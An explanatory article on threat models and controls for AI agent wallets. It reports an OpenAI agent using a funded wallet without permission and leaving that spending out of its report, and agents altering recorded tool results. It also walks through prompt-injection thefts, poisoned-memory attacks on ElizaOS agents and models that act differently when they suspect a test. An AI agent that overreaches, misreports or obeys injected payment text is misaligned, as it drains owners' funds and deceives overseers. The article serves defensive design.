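# Threat models for AI agent wallets: which attacker capabilities to assume and which controls survive them

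## Agent wallets and how a threat model is written for one

An agent wallet is an account from which an AI agent can start payments or blockchain transactions. The agent is a program built around a large language model. It takes a goal in ordinary language, reads what it needs and acts by calling tools, including one that moves money. People use such wallets to pay invoices, buy data and software services, trade tokens and manage an organisation's reserves. The money may sit in a crypto account, in a stored balance at a company, or behind payment credentials that the owner has lent to the agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security in commerce, uses "digital wallet" for all of these.

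A threat model for an agent wallet is a written statement of what an attacker can do, what the designer assumes, and how much the owner can still lose. A theft in the spring of 2026 shows why it must cover more than stolen keys. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a wallet at Bankr, a service that gives a wallet to every account on the social network X that interacts with it. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, an attacker posted a coded reply that got Grok to issue a transfer order, and Bankr signed and sent three billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000 at the time, to the attacker's address. The code was Morse, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The signature was valid, and the attacker didn't steal a key or exploit a flaw in a contract.

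### Keys, signatures and accounts

On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, the right to spend comes from a private key, which is a long secret number. The holder uses a signing algorithm to sign a transaction ("send 5 ETH to this address") with the key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key without learning the private one. *Ethereum accounts*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, explains that owners hold keys rather than cryptocurrency, which stays on the ledger. The network can therefore confirm that a signature fits an account, but not that the owner wanted the payment.

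Ethereum has two types of account. Anyone who has the private key to an externally owned account can send any amount from it to any recipient. Code on the chain controls a contract account, which has no private key. A smart-contract wallet is a contract account that holds someone's funds under spending rules, such as a daily limit or a list of allowed recipients. Its code checks each transaction against these rules and either makes the payment or rejects it.

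A smart-contract wallet lets its owner lend an agent part of their authority, usually through a session key, a credential that lets the agent sign only certain transactions and usually expires. *Session Keys* (2026), from the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, describes the life cycle. The owner chooses the permitted actions, a volume limit and an expiry time, then confirms them on the hardware wallet, a small device that keeps a private key away from the computer. The agent signs with its own key, and the smart-contract wallet checks each transaction against the owner's limits. The key lapses at the expiry time, or earlier if the owner revokes it. An attacker who takes over the agent can do whatever the session allows, so the possible damage depends on the limits the owner set.

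### One payment from request to settlement

Suppose a company asks its agent to pay a contractor's invoice of $2,000 in USDC, a token that its issuer aims to keep at one dollar. The user controls this first step by writing the request.

The agent then opens the invoice, so it is now reading text from the contractor, or someone posing as the contractor, and not just text from the user. A model developer trained the model, and the company or a software supplier runs the program that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls. The text, model and program together produce a proposal to send a specific amount of a specific asset to a specific address.

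The next step is the gate, a check outside the agent that a payment must pass before anyone signs or executes it. The owner usually picks the rules, and a wallet provider runs the check. *Architecture*, the crypto company MetaMask's documentation for its agent wallet, describes a wallet service that can simulate the transaction to preview its effects, scan it for threats with technology from the security firm Blockaid, and check it against the owner's policies.

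If the scan flags the payment or a policy requires approval, the payment waits for the consent of an approver, which can be a person, a group or an automated reviewer. In MetaMask's case, the owner approves through a phone app or by email. Whoever produces the approval screen controls what the approver knows when deciding, and in many systems the agent supplies part of the screen's text.

The next step is signing. In MetaMask's server mode, the key stays on a server, inside an isolated part of the processor, and the agent can request signatures without seeing the key. An owner can instead supply a recovery phrase, from which software derives the keys. In that case, the settings that decide how the service enforces policies ("Guard Mode" and "Beast Mode") do not apply. A threat model for this product has to specify whether it covers server mode or a recovery phrase.

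In the last step, settlement, the signed transaction goes to the network and typically waits in a public queue until a block producer includes it. Nobody on the owner's side controls this step. Traders who see the pending transaction can place their own before and after it, and the administrator of a contract that the payment uses may be able to change that contract in the meantime.

Many payments skip part of the path. Mao and colleagues grade autonomy on four levels. At level 0 the agent only advises, at level 1 people approve exceptions, at level 2 they review periodically, and at level 3 they set goals and leave each transaction to the agent. At the upper levels there is often no approver. The same survey describes x402, a protocol for paying over the web in which a server answers a request with the code "402 Payment Required" and machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays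 and repeats the request. The agent therefore gets its payment instructions from the stranger it is paying.

### Strangers' text and final payments

Prompt injection is text that someone places where an agent will read it, to make the agent act for them. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief, distinguishes direct injection, where a user types the malicious text into the system, from indirect injection, where the agent retrieves the text in a web page, document or tool output. The indirect form is the main worry for wallets, since the person typing is normally the owner. The distinction was less clear for Grok's wallet, because anyone on X could address Grok.

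Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives instructions and data together as one stream of text. Programmers can dependably prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by sending the command and the data separately. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that these methods try to add a distinction the technology does not inherently make. The NCSC prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into misusing the authority it holds for someone else. The injected text also need not look like a command. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the most effective attacks in practice increasingly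 resemble social engineering, and an invoice with a changed account number contains no suspicious phrase for a filter to catch.

Attackers already write such text to obtain payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes live websites that pose as documentation for software libraries. One site placed text off-screen, where an agent would read it but a person would not see it. The text presented a $3 licence key as the routine fix for an error message and offered payment by card or a transfer of about 0.0012 ETH. Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, using 26 different models, and the agent paid with four of them. These findings are stronger evidence of attempts and susceptibility than of actual losses, because the payments that had reached the attacker's address were for larger sums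 and may have come from other schemes.

An agent that pays invoices has to read text written by strangers, so some bad proposals will get through. How much harm each one does depends on whether the owner can undo it. Owners can usually dispute a card payment, but not a blockchain payment. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) lists this finality among the properties that distinguish a blockchain transaction from an ordinary call to a web service. It also lists the fact that anyone who holds the signing key can spend the funds, and that pending transactions sit in a public queue where other parties can try to profit from them. In the Grok case, the ledger had no mechanism for returning the money. About 80% of it did come back, but the token's community group maintained that the attacker offered it only after the group had obtained his personal details.

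### Assets, capabilities, trusted components, guarantee

The assets are what an attacker could take or damage, and the list should include more than balances. On Ethereum, an owner can sign an allowance, which gives another address standing permission to withdraw a certain token later. Signing one moves no money, so a check of balances alone won't detect a problem until the attacker uses the allowance. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026), a design for a gate that comes with a proof about what it lets through, covers allowances and contract ownership as well as balances. For an agent that pays through a browser, *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) includes the user's logged-in sessions and stored credentials among the assets.

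Ghosh's threat model gives the attacker two broad capabilities. The attacker can put any content into anything the agent reads, so the agent may propose any transaction. The attacker can also see the pending transaction and act on the chain between the gate's check and the transaction's execution. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also makes the first assumption, that once an attacker's text enters a model's context, the attacker chooses the output. This assumption is reasonable even though 22 of Zscaler's 26 models did not pay, because nobody can list in advance the wordings that will work on a given model, and an attacker can keep trying new ones. A control that holds for every possible proposal works whatever wording the attacker uses.

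The assumption also covers cases with no attacker. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reported that an internal OpenAI model assigned to update a crypto trading app failed to get free test tokens and used a funded wallet without permission to pay its fees. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. A gate designed for the worst possible proposals does not have to distinguish those caused by an injection from those caused by the agent's own bad judgement.

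A trusted component is a part of the system that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. The label doesn't mean the component is reliable. Ghosh names five: the gate's code and its sole custody of the signing key, the wallet contract's checking function, token contracts that report balances correctly, a price source that is accurate to within a stated margin, and a policy that matches what the owner wants. Irshad and colleagues trust the user's typed instruction, the agent's code, the browser's own interface and the operating system. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted but excludes a compromised operating-system kernel, physical attacks on the key-holding hardware and attacks that infer secrets from timing.

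Such exclusions are legitimate, but a reader should check whether each one holds in the actual deployment. For example, the work on content masking relies on website owners to label the untrusted regions of their pages. That is reasonable for a shop with customer reviews, but not for the fake documentation sites that Zscaler found, where the attacker owns the page.

The guarantee combines the other parts of the threat model into one claim. It states the maximum loss that an attacker with given capabilities can cause in a given period, assuming the trusted components work as expected. A claim like "the agent cannot be drained" specifies no attacker, amount, period or assumptions, so its author can explain away any theft by saying that the key leaked, that the owner approved the transfer, or that $4,000 is too little to count as a drain.

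Ghosh's guarantee is one that a sceptic can try to break. For each transaction, let *V* be the value leaving the wallet and *L* the net fall in the wallet's value, both after subtracting payments to recipients on an allowlist (a fixed list of recipients, contracts or functions that the gate permits). In the tested configuration every transaction that executes must satisfy

*L* ≤ 0.03 × *V* + $25,

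and the running total of *L* over a session must not exceed $5,000. Both limits must hold for any prices within 0.5% of the reference prices. An agent that exchanges $10,000 of one token for another may thus lose up to $325 to fees and poor prices, and no more, whatever happens on the chain after the check.

Refuting this guarantee requires an attacker who stays within the granted capabilities and causes a loss above the limit. Ghosh tested an attacker who steers the agent into 20 or 30 exchanges through the attacker's own trading pool, each losing about 1.8%. In nine of ten runs, the attacker took between $4,530 and $4,760. For the purposes of a threat model, the control survived because the guarantee held against an attacker with that capability, even though the owner lost more than $4,500 in those runs. The $5,000 limit applies per session, so an agent that opens ten sessions a day exposes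 its owner to losses of up to $50,000 a day. Owners have to calculate this daily total themselves.

The definition of loss needs as much scrutiny as the number. Payments to allowlisted recipients don't count as losses, up to a cap for each recipient, so the guarantee doesn't cover a forged reminder that makes the agent pay the right contractor twice. An audit of Ghosh's first draft found a subtler gap. The draft credited the amount the agent meant to pay, so a token that takes a fee on each transfer could divert part of a payment to an attacker without increasing the measured loss. Ghosh changed the rule to credit the amount the recipient receives.

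Success rates help to compare controls, but they don't establish the most that a new attack could take. Ghosh's gate prevented harm in 131 of 140 attack scenarios, and Irshad and colleagues cut attack success to 0% on a benchmark of 24 scenarios, which also included legitimate tasks. In both cases the designers wrote the attacks themselves, as Ghosh says outright about the 131 figure.

### Seven capabilities

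A walk along the payment path, asking at each step what an attacker might control, turns up seven capabilities.

| Capability | Example |
|---|---|
| Steer the agent to propose any payment | Hidden text on a web page presents a payment as the fix for an error |
| Change conditions after the check | A token's owner raises its transfer fee once the gate has passed the payment |
| Mislead an honest approver | Padding pushes the real recipient out of view on the approval screen |
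| Take many small amounts within the rules | Thirty exchanges each lose a little less than the limit |
| Supply the data the gate reads | A dishonest token contract reports a false balance |
| Compromise approvers or their devices | Malware on the owner's phone gives consent |
| Change the rules, keys or code | An intruder adds an address to the allowlist or copies the signing key |

The list makes a published guarantee quicker to read. Ghosh's guarantee covers an attacker who steers the agent, changes conditions after the check and takes many small amounts. It depends on the gate's data, keys and code being trustworthy, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who controls them. The design has no approver, so attacks that mislead or compromise one don't apply.

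Real attackers combine capabilities. The Grok thief first gave the wallet a Bankr membership token, which switched on the agent's full transfer tools, then posted the reply that steered the agent. The gift changed the rules without a break-in. Bankr had once blocked replies from Grok to prevent this sort of chain, but its developers dropped the block when they rewrote the software. A threat model that reserves the last row of the table for sophisticated intruders would have missed both the gift and the dropped block.

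### Four views on where safety should rest

Few people who build or study agent wallets would rely on a single control. MetaMask's product, for example, has policies, approvals and loss cover. Builders and researchers disagree about which control must still work when the others fail.

Model developers put the most work into securing the agent itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who train agents to prioritize security and to rank instructions by source. The agent has the context of the task, whereas a gate may receive only a well-formed transfer to a plausible address. Developers do not present this training as a complete answer, and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

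Wallet engineers and smart contract auditors tend to start instead with fixed rules outside the agent. The auditing firm QuillAudits argues that an AI should never police its own actions because it is the part most open to manipulation. Ghosh's design also fits this approach, since it assumes nothing about the agent. These rules hold however persuasive the injected text is, but they cover only the cases their author anticipated.

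Hardware wallet makers prefer to make safety depend on human approval. Ledger calls the human owner the "root of trust" for any authority an agent receives. Irshad and colleagues also favor human approval but think most approval screens can't be trusted, because their text comes from the model or the web page. They propose building the screen from the pending action itself. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes and irreversible actions, but concedes that oversight may be illusory when users click through prompts.

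The remaining view is that some attacks will succeed, so the losses they can cause should be limited. The NCSC is its best-known advocate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports its advice to reduce both the risk and the impact, and to avoid using language models where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Companies that sell loss cover apply the same idea commercially. MetaMask covers up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that its checks deemed safe, which doesn't prevent theft but shifts part of the loss to MetaMask.

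## Relying on the agent to resist manipulation

Suppose the contractor's $2,000 invoice arrives with a new payment address. A gate that checks only the amount and the address format would pass it. The agent may have the contract, the earlier invoices and the owner's emails, so it can notice that the contractor has used one address for two years and that the new one came from an unfamiliar sender. It can also recognise a forged reminder for a bill it has already paid, where Ghosh's guarantee wouldn't count the second payment as a loss. Fixed rules would catch these cases only if the owner had thought of each one beforehand. Only the agent, or a person who reads the same material, can judge whether a payment fits what the user wanted.

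Recent models have become much better at resisting manipulation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes injection tests in the system cards that accompany its new models. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, including unintended payments. Gray Swan selected the benchmark's 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and British government AI institutes, describe the competition behind the benchmark. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. In the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to calling a payment tool, the rate after fifteen attempts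 was 0.0%.

Earlier models did far worse. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against that model within ten attempts 33.6% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan test. Agents that operate a computer through its screen were even more vulnerable. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it ran without extra safeguards. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 such scenarios and in only 2 of 2,800 attempts.

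OpenAI's figures are less favourable but also low. The company's October figure for GPT-6 Sol, reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, implies a failure rate of about 2.9%. In August its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The article adds that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. The choice of model matters a good deal, since attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against most of the frontier models from other developers between 24% and 53% of the time within fifteen attempts.

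### How far the rates depend on the attacker

An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and adjusts to it, is a harder test than a fixed set of known attacks, which Anthropic warns can give a false sense of security. Its card therefore also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. "Probes" are an added safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and "auto mode" adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

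| Test of Fable 5.1 | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, no safeguards | Written against an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser, auto mode | The same | 10 per scenario | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, no probes | Shade | 200 per scenario | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, no probes | Stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
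| Coding, with probes | Stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The stronger version of the Shade attacker trained longer on more varied attacks, while the 40 coding scenarios stayed the same. It raised the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 had looked more robust than the older Fable 5 against the first version but was slightly less robust against the second. An owner who picked a model by its resistance to the first attacker would therefore have learned little about its resistance to the next one.

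Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking, and that repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. This argument is fair for a company's private agent with an unusual set-up, but weaker for open-source agent software or a wallet product that anyone can sign up for, because an attacker can practise on their own copy for as long as they like and send the owner only the attack that worked. The coding results also don't transfer directly to payments. The card reports the stronger attacker only for coding, so we can't tell from it how a payment agent would do against an attacker trained that hard on payments. I expect the attack success rate to rise, as it did for every model in the coding test, but the size of the rise is unknown.

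Measured attack success rates can change when a benchmark adds scenarios and attacks, even if the attacker is no more capable. In July, The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate for attackers within fifteen attempts against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. If no attack works in 110 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to scenarios and attacks like those tested. The security company PromptArmor claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but a single working attack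 is enough to disprove a claim of immunity.

The model named on the product may also not be the one that reads the attacker's text. When Anthropic's filters detect a possible cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger Shade's successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through this fallback, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This result is encouraging for Fable 5.1, although the filters may have diverted the most dangerous requests away from it. An owner therefore depends on the resistance of the whole service, including any older model it falls back on.

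Models may also behave differently outside tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models. In 35% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The share was 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. These audits did not test injection, and cheema objects that Anthropic hasn't estimated how the awareness changes behaviour, so the injection rates could be too high or too low.

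### From one attempt to two hundred

Could a threat model nevertheless assume that a well-trained agent will never propose certain payments, such as sending the whole balance to a stranger? A low success rate per attempt doesn't support this. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.5%, between the single-attempt success rates against Opus 5 (0.4%) and Fable 5 (0.6%) on the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, it is still about 18%. Two hundred attempts isn't many for an agent that reads public web pages or replies on social media, where a stranger can post for almost nothing.

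Real attempts are not independent, and in tests the formula overestimated how often repeated attacks succeed. With probes on, the first Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.39% of attempts. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success within 200 attempts in 54% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 11 of 40 (27.5%). For Opus 4.5, The Decoder reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred, while the formula predicts 99% for a hundred.

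The reason is that some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, so successes cluster. An attacker who has failed fifty times in one situation is probably facing a hard one. In the extreme case, every attack succeeds against one deployment in 200 and none succeeds against the others. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen deployment have only a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula therefore overstates the chance of a first loss for a single owner facing a fixed set of attacks.

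The same clustering makes the losses larger once they start. In the extreme case, the unlucky owner loses money on every attempt until something else stops the payments. Wallets that run on the same model and software also tend to fail together, since wording that works on one is likely to work on the others. Anthropic makes this point about email, where an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes. A company that provides ten thousand wallets therefore can't treat their risks as independent.

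The formula also leaves out attackers' ability to learn. It treats *p* as a fixed property of the model, but *p* depends on the text the attacker chooses. A benchmark estimates the average success rate over a sample of attacks, so it can't guarantee that the agent will resist the best attack anyone will find. After enough practice on a copy of the agent, an attacker may need only one attempt on the real wallet, and the owner would see no earlier failed attempts as a warning.

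A threat model should assume that the agent may propose any payment its tools allow. An owner can make some payments impossible by removing tools, for example by letting the agent read balances but not send funds. The software around the model enforces that restriction, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### False records in the agent's memory

The argument for relying on the agent was that it knows the context, but an attacker who can write part of that context can use it to mislead the agent. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade crypto and post on social media. Bots built with ElizaOS together managed more than $25 million at the time.

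The researchers began with a simple injection. They connected an agent to an account on X and to a wallet, then posted a reply asking it to send 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real funds. They could stop this attack by wrapping the replies in tags that marked them as data and telling the model not to follow instructions inside the tags.

The defence failed when the researchers attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept its conversation history in one database, shared across users and platforms, and fed it back to the model as context. On Discord, the attacker sent a message containing an invented exchange, formatted like the agent's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the entire message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent retrieved the false record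 and sent the test funds to the attacker's address. The user's request was genuine and contained nothing a filter could have flagged. In a second version, the researchers assumed the attacker could write to the database and planted an instruction to replace the recipient of all future transfers. This attack also worked on a test network.

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and over 500 attacks, and ran its multi-step tasks on four models of the time. They used the same core text for ordinary injections and for false memories. The ordinary injections also had a persuasive wrapper that addressed the user by name, yet their success rate fell close to zero on the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. False memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model. One defence told the agent to ask the user for confirmation before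 any financial transaction, but agents often went ahead anyway when the false memory was subtle, such as a record describing a vote as pre-approved. A confirmation step that exists only as an instruction to the model doesn't count as a gate, because an attack that manipulates the model can also bypass the step.

Training helped much more than instructions. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on examples of memory injection cut the attack success rate on simple tasks from 85.1% to 1.7% and made the model slightly better at its normal work. This is good evidence that developers can train models to distrust planted records. The result doesn't show how the trained model would do against an attacker who adapts to it, because the 121 test attacks were fixed and of the same general type as the training examples. The four commercial models are now old, and current ones may well resist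 the original attacks.

Later work suggests that stored state is still a problem, even for systems that monitor the agent from outside. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) studied attacks that split an instruction into harmless-looking fragments across dozens of sessions. The fragments come together only in a memory store, file or database. One detector judged each session separately, and another read the log of all sessions. When the attacks were visible only across sessions, each detector caught about half the share of attacks that it did in an easier set. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and detectors built on one family of models. A third design, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments for review, held up better.

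An attacker can also bypass the model's judgement by forging the user's input. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant ran any of nine built-in tasks after a click, without checking that the click came from a person, so another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email. Training a model to put the user's instructions first offers little protection against this attack, because the order appears to come from the user.

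### Losses without an attacker

Injection rates also leave out the payments an agent gets wrong without being attacked. Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with its own crypto wallet, sent away about 52 million tokens by mistake. A limit on transfer size could have prevented this kind of mistake, but even perfect resistance to injection would not have.

The OpenAI research model that paid fees from someone else's test wallet made a different kind of error. Grigera Naón reports that the model considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the account's recovery phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending about three months later, in an audit of earlier runs.

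The omission matters to anyone who plans to supervise an agent by reading its summaries. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's own account is not sufficient evidence of what it did. The paper cites an investigation of another incident, which found that agents had altered the recorded results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. An owner should therefore compare the agent's report with records the agent cannot edit, such as the blockchain ledger and a log kept by the wallet service. In the OpenAI case, even the owner's wallet records would have shown nothing, because the money came from somebody else's account, and a gate on the owner's wallet would not have held the keys to that account.

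### Treating the agent as controlled

For the first capability in the table, steering the agent, the safe assumption is therefore Ghosh's broad one, that the agent may propose any payment its tools allow. Rules strict enough for a hostile agent will also block some useful payments, and Patlan and colleagues note that users who want automated trading may find such restrictions impractical. An owner may reasonably accept more risk in return for more freedom, but the guarantee should then state the larger possible loss, without reducing the figure because of the agent's good record.

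Under this assumption, the agent's resistance doesn't lower the guaranteed maximum loss, but it still affects how often the owner loses money. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 hostile messages a year and a gate limits the loss from each successful one to $5,000. At a success rate of 1%, the owner can expect ten successes and a loss of up to $50,000. At 0.1%, the owner can expect one success and a loss of up to $5,000. The expected number of successes is the number of messages times the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. The estimate is useful for budgeting and comparing models if the success rate is realistic, but it is not a limit on losses because an attacker who adapts can raise that rate.

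A resistant model also protects things the gate doesn't check, such as the owner's private emails or other people's accounts, and it can flag a suspicious payment that satisfies every rule. It sends fewer bad proposals to the approver, who is then less likely to start approving them out of habit. When the agent recognises an injection and refuses it, the refusal is also a warning that someone is targeting the wallet, provided the software records it and somebody reads the log.

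## Relying on fixed rules outside the agent

A check that compares a payment amount with a limit gives the same result whatever the agent has read. People who rely on such checks assume that the agent may propose any payment, and leave the decision to code that works on addresses, amounts and times and doesn't interpret text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action, and places enforcement entirely outside it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does the same for agents that run commands on a computer, and also assumes that the attacker knows every rule. Wallet owners should assume that too, since anyone can read a smart-contract wallet's code on the blockchain.

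Fixed rules can take earlier events into account. In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, the gate blocks an email if it goes to an outsider, was influenced by untrusted text, and carries secret data. Software outside the model tracks which events influenced which. A wallet owner could write a similar rule that holds any payment whose recipient address came from a stranger's document, unless the address is already on the allowlist. This rule would stop payment of the $2,000 invoice with the changed address without anyone having to judge whether the invoice looked genuine. The tracking software is therefore a trusted component, because a payment passes if the software fails to record where the address came from.

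Supporters of this view don't expect fixed rules to cover every decision. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that hard limits, such as spending caps and approved recipients, should be enforced as close to the wallet as possible, while decisions that depend on interpreting meaning need other controls, such as alerts for unusual behaviour and referral to a person.

### Caps and allowlists

When the agent pays the contractor in USDC, it sends the transaction to the USDC contract, not to the contractor. The call data (the instructions attached to the transaction) holds a four-byte code for the "transfer" function, followed by the contractor's address and the amount. A gate has to check each of these separately.

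MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists the rules that an owner can attach to an agent's permission. One rule limits which contracts the agent may call, and another limits which functions. If the owner sets only these two, allowing the USDC contract and its transfer function, the agent can pay anyone, because neither rule checks the recipient's address in the call data. To limit payments to one contractor, the owner needs a further rule that compares the bytes at a given position in the call data with the contractor's address. MetaMask recommends this rule only for values of fixed length, and calls it tedious and error-prone for others. The strictest rule requires the whole transaction to match a stored copy, which works for a fixed monthly payment but not for an invoice that varies.

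A spending cap uses the token, the amount and a record of earlier spending to block any payment that would take the total over the limit. MetaMask's caps can apply to the life of the permission or to a period such as a day, and a separate rule limits how many times the agent may use the permission. Owners should check what a cap counts, because a cap on transfers alone would miss an allowance. *Agent wallets* (2026), a guide from Alchemy, which sells blockchain developer tools, describes session keys that count a token's transfers and allowances against the same cap.

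Some wallets instead use a blocklist, which names known bad addresses and lets everything else through. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested 39 browser wallets and security checkers and found that 29 gave no warning about payments to known phishing addresses. Of the ten that could recognise such addresses, seven identified only 8.56% of them on average and missed all those reported in the previous two months. Banning an action is also difficult, because contracts often offer several ways to do the same thing. Twenty of the products treated equivalent ways of granting unlimited access differently, so an attacker could choose one that raised no alarm. An allowlist refuses unfamiliar addresses and functions by default, but it also refuses legitimate new ones until the owner adds them.

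### Session keys and delegated permissions

Caps and allowlists limit an agent only if it can't pay by another route, so the owner gives it a restricted credential in place of the main key. With MetaMask's version, a delegated permission, the owner signs a statement that names the agent's account and the rules attached to it. This step moves no money and needs no transaction. To pay, the agent later sends the statement and the proposed payment to a contract called the Delegation Manager, which carries out these steps:

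1. It checks that the caller is the named agent, that the owner's signature is valid and that the owner hasn't disabled the permission.
2. It runs each rule's "before" check, for example on the recipient or the running total.
3. It has the owner's account make the payment.
4. It runs each rule's "after" check, for example on how much a balance has changed.

If any check fails, the chain cancels the whole transaction, including the payment. An agent can pass part of its permission to another agent but cannot widen it, so an agent with a 100 USDC limit can give a helper a limit of 50 USDC but not 200.

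MetaMask warns that a permission with no rules gives unlimited authority over the account, and that anyone can use a permission that doesn't name an agent. Apps therefore can't ask for a raw delegation through MetaMask's browser extension. They have to make a structured request, which the extension shows in readable form. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions* gives the example of letting an app spend 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ETH.

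An owner can't tell which rules apply just from the standards a wallet supports. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein et al., 2024) defines how an app requests a permission from a wallet, and other standards cover enforcement. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), a forum post by a developer of a related standard, points out that ERC-7710, the delegation standard behind MetaMask's system, defines only the function for using a permission. The caps and allowlists come from MetaMask's own software, so another wallet could follow the same standard and enforce none of them. Some products also still offer the broadest grants. Alchemy's session keys include a "root" permission that gives full access, which the company describes as very dangerous.

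### Where the rules run

Some products enforce the rules before anyone signs. Alqithami describes wallets that split the signing key into shares held by the agent, the owner's device and a policy service. The service contributes its share only if the payment meets the rules. In other designs, isolated hardware holds the whole key, checks the amount, destination and deadline, and refuses to sign if any of them breaks the policy. According to Alchemy's comparison, the wallet companies Turnkey and Cobo also enforce rules before signing, Turnkey inside such hardware and Cobo on a server. Crossmint, another provider, puts its rules in the wallet contract, where the chain enforces them. Mao and colleagues add two more places on the chain where rules can be enforced: the contract that receives the agent's call and the token contract that tracks allowances.

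Where the rules are enforced affects how quickly an owner can stop a misbehaving agent. A server can reject the agent's next request as soon as the owner revokes access. Changing an on-chain rule requires a transaction, and the agent can keep spending until the network includes it in a block. Alchemy therefore advises owners to put the emergency stop in a server or isolated hardware and keep the on-chain rules as a second line of defence. Alchemy sells a server-side check, but its argument follows from how blockchains work. On-chain rules are slower to change but harder to bypass, because they still apply when an attacker gets around the server.

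### Previews and second opinions

Call data alone doesn't reveal what an unfamiliar contract will do. A function called "ClaimRewards" may take the caller's money, and 15 of the products in *WalletProbe* displayed such names without any warning. A simulation runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the chain's current state and records which balances change. A gate can refuse the transaction if the simulated loss is too large.

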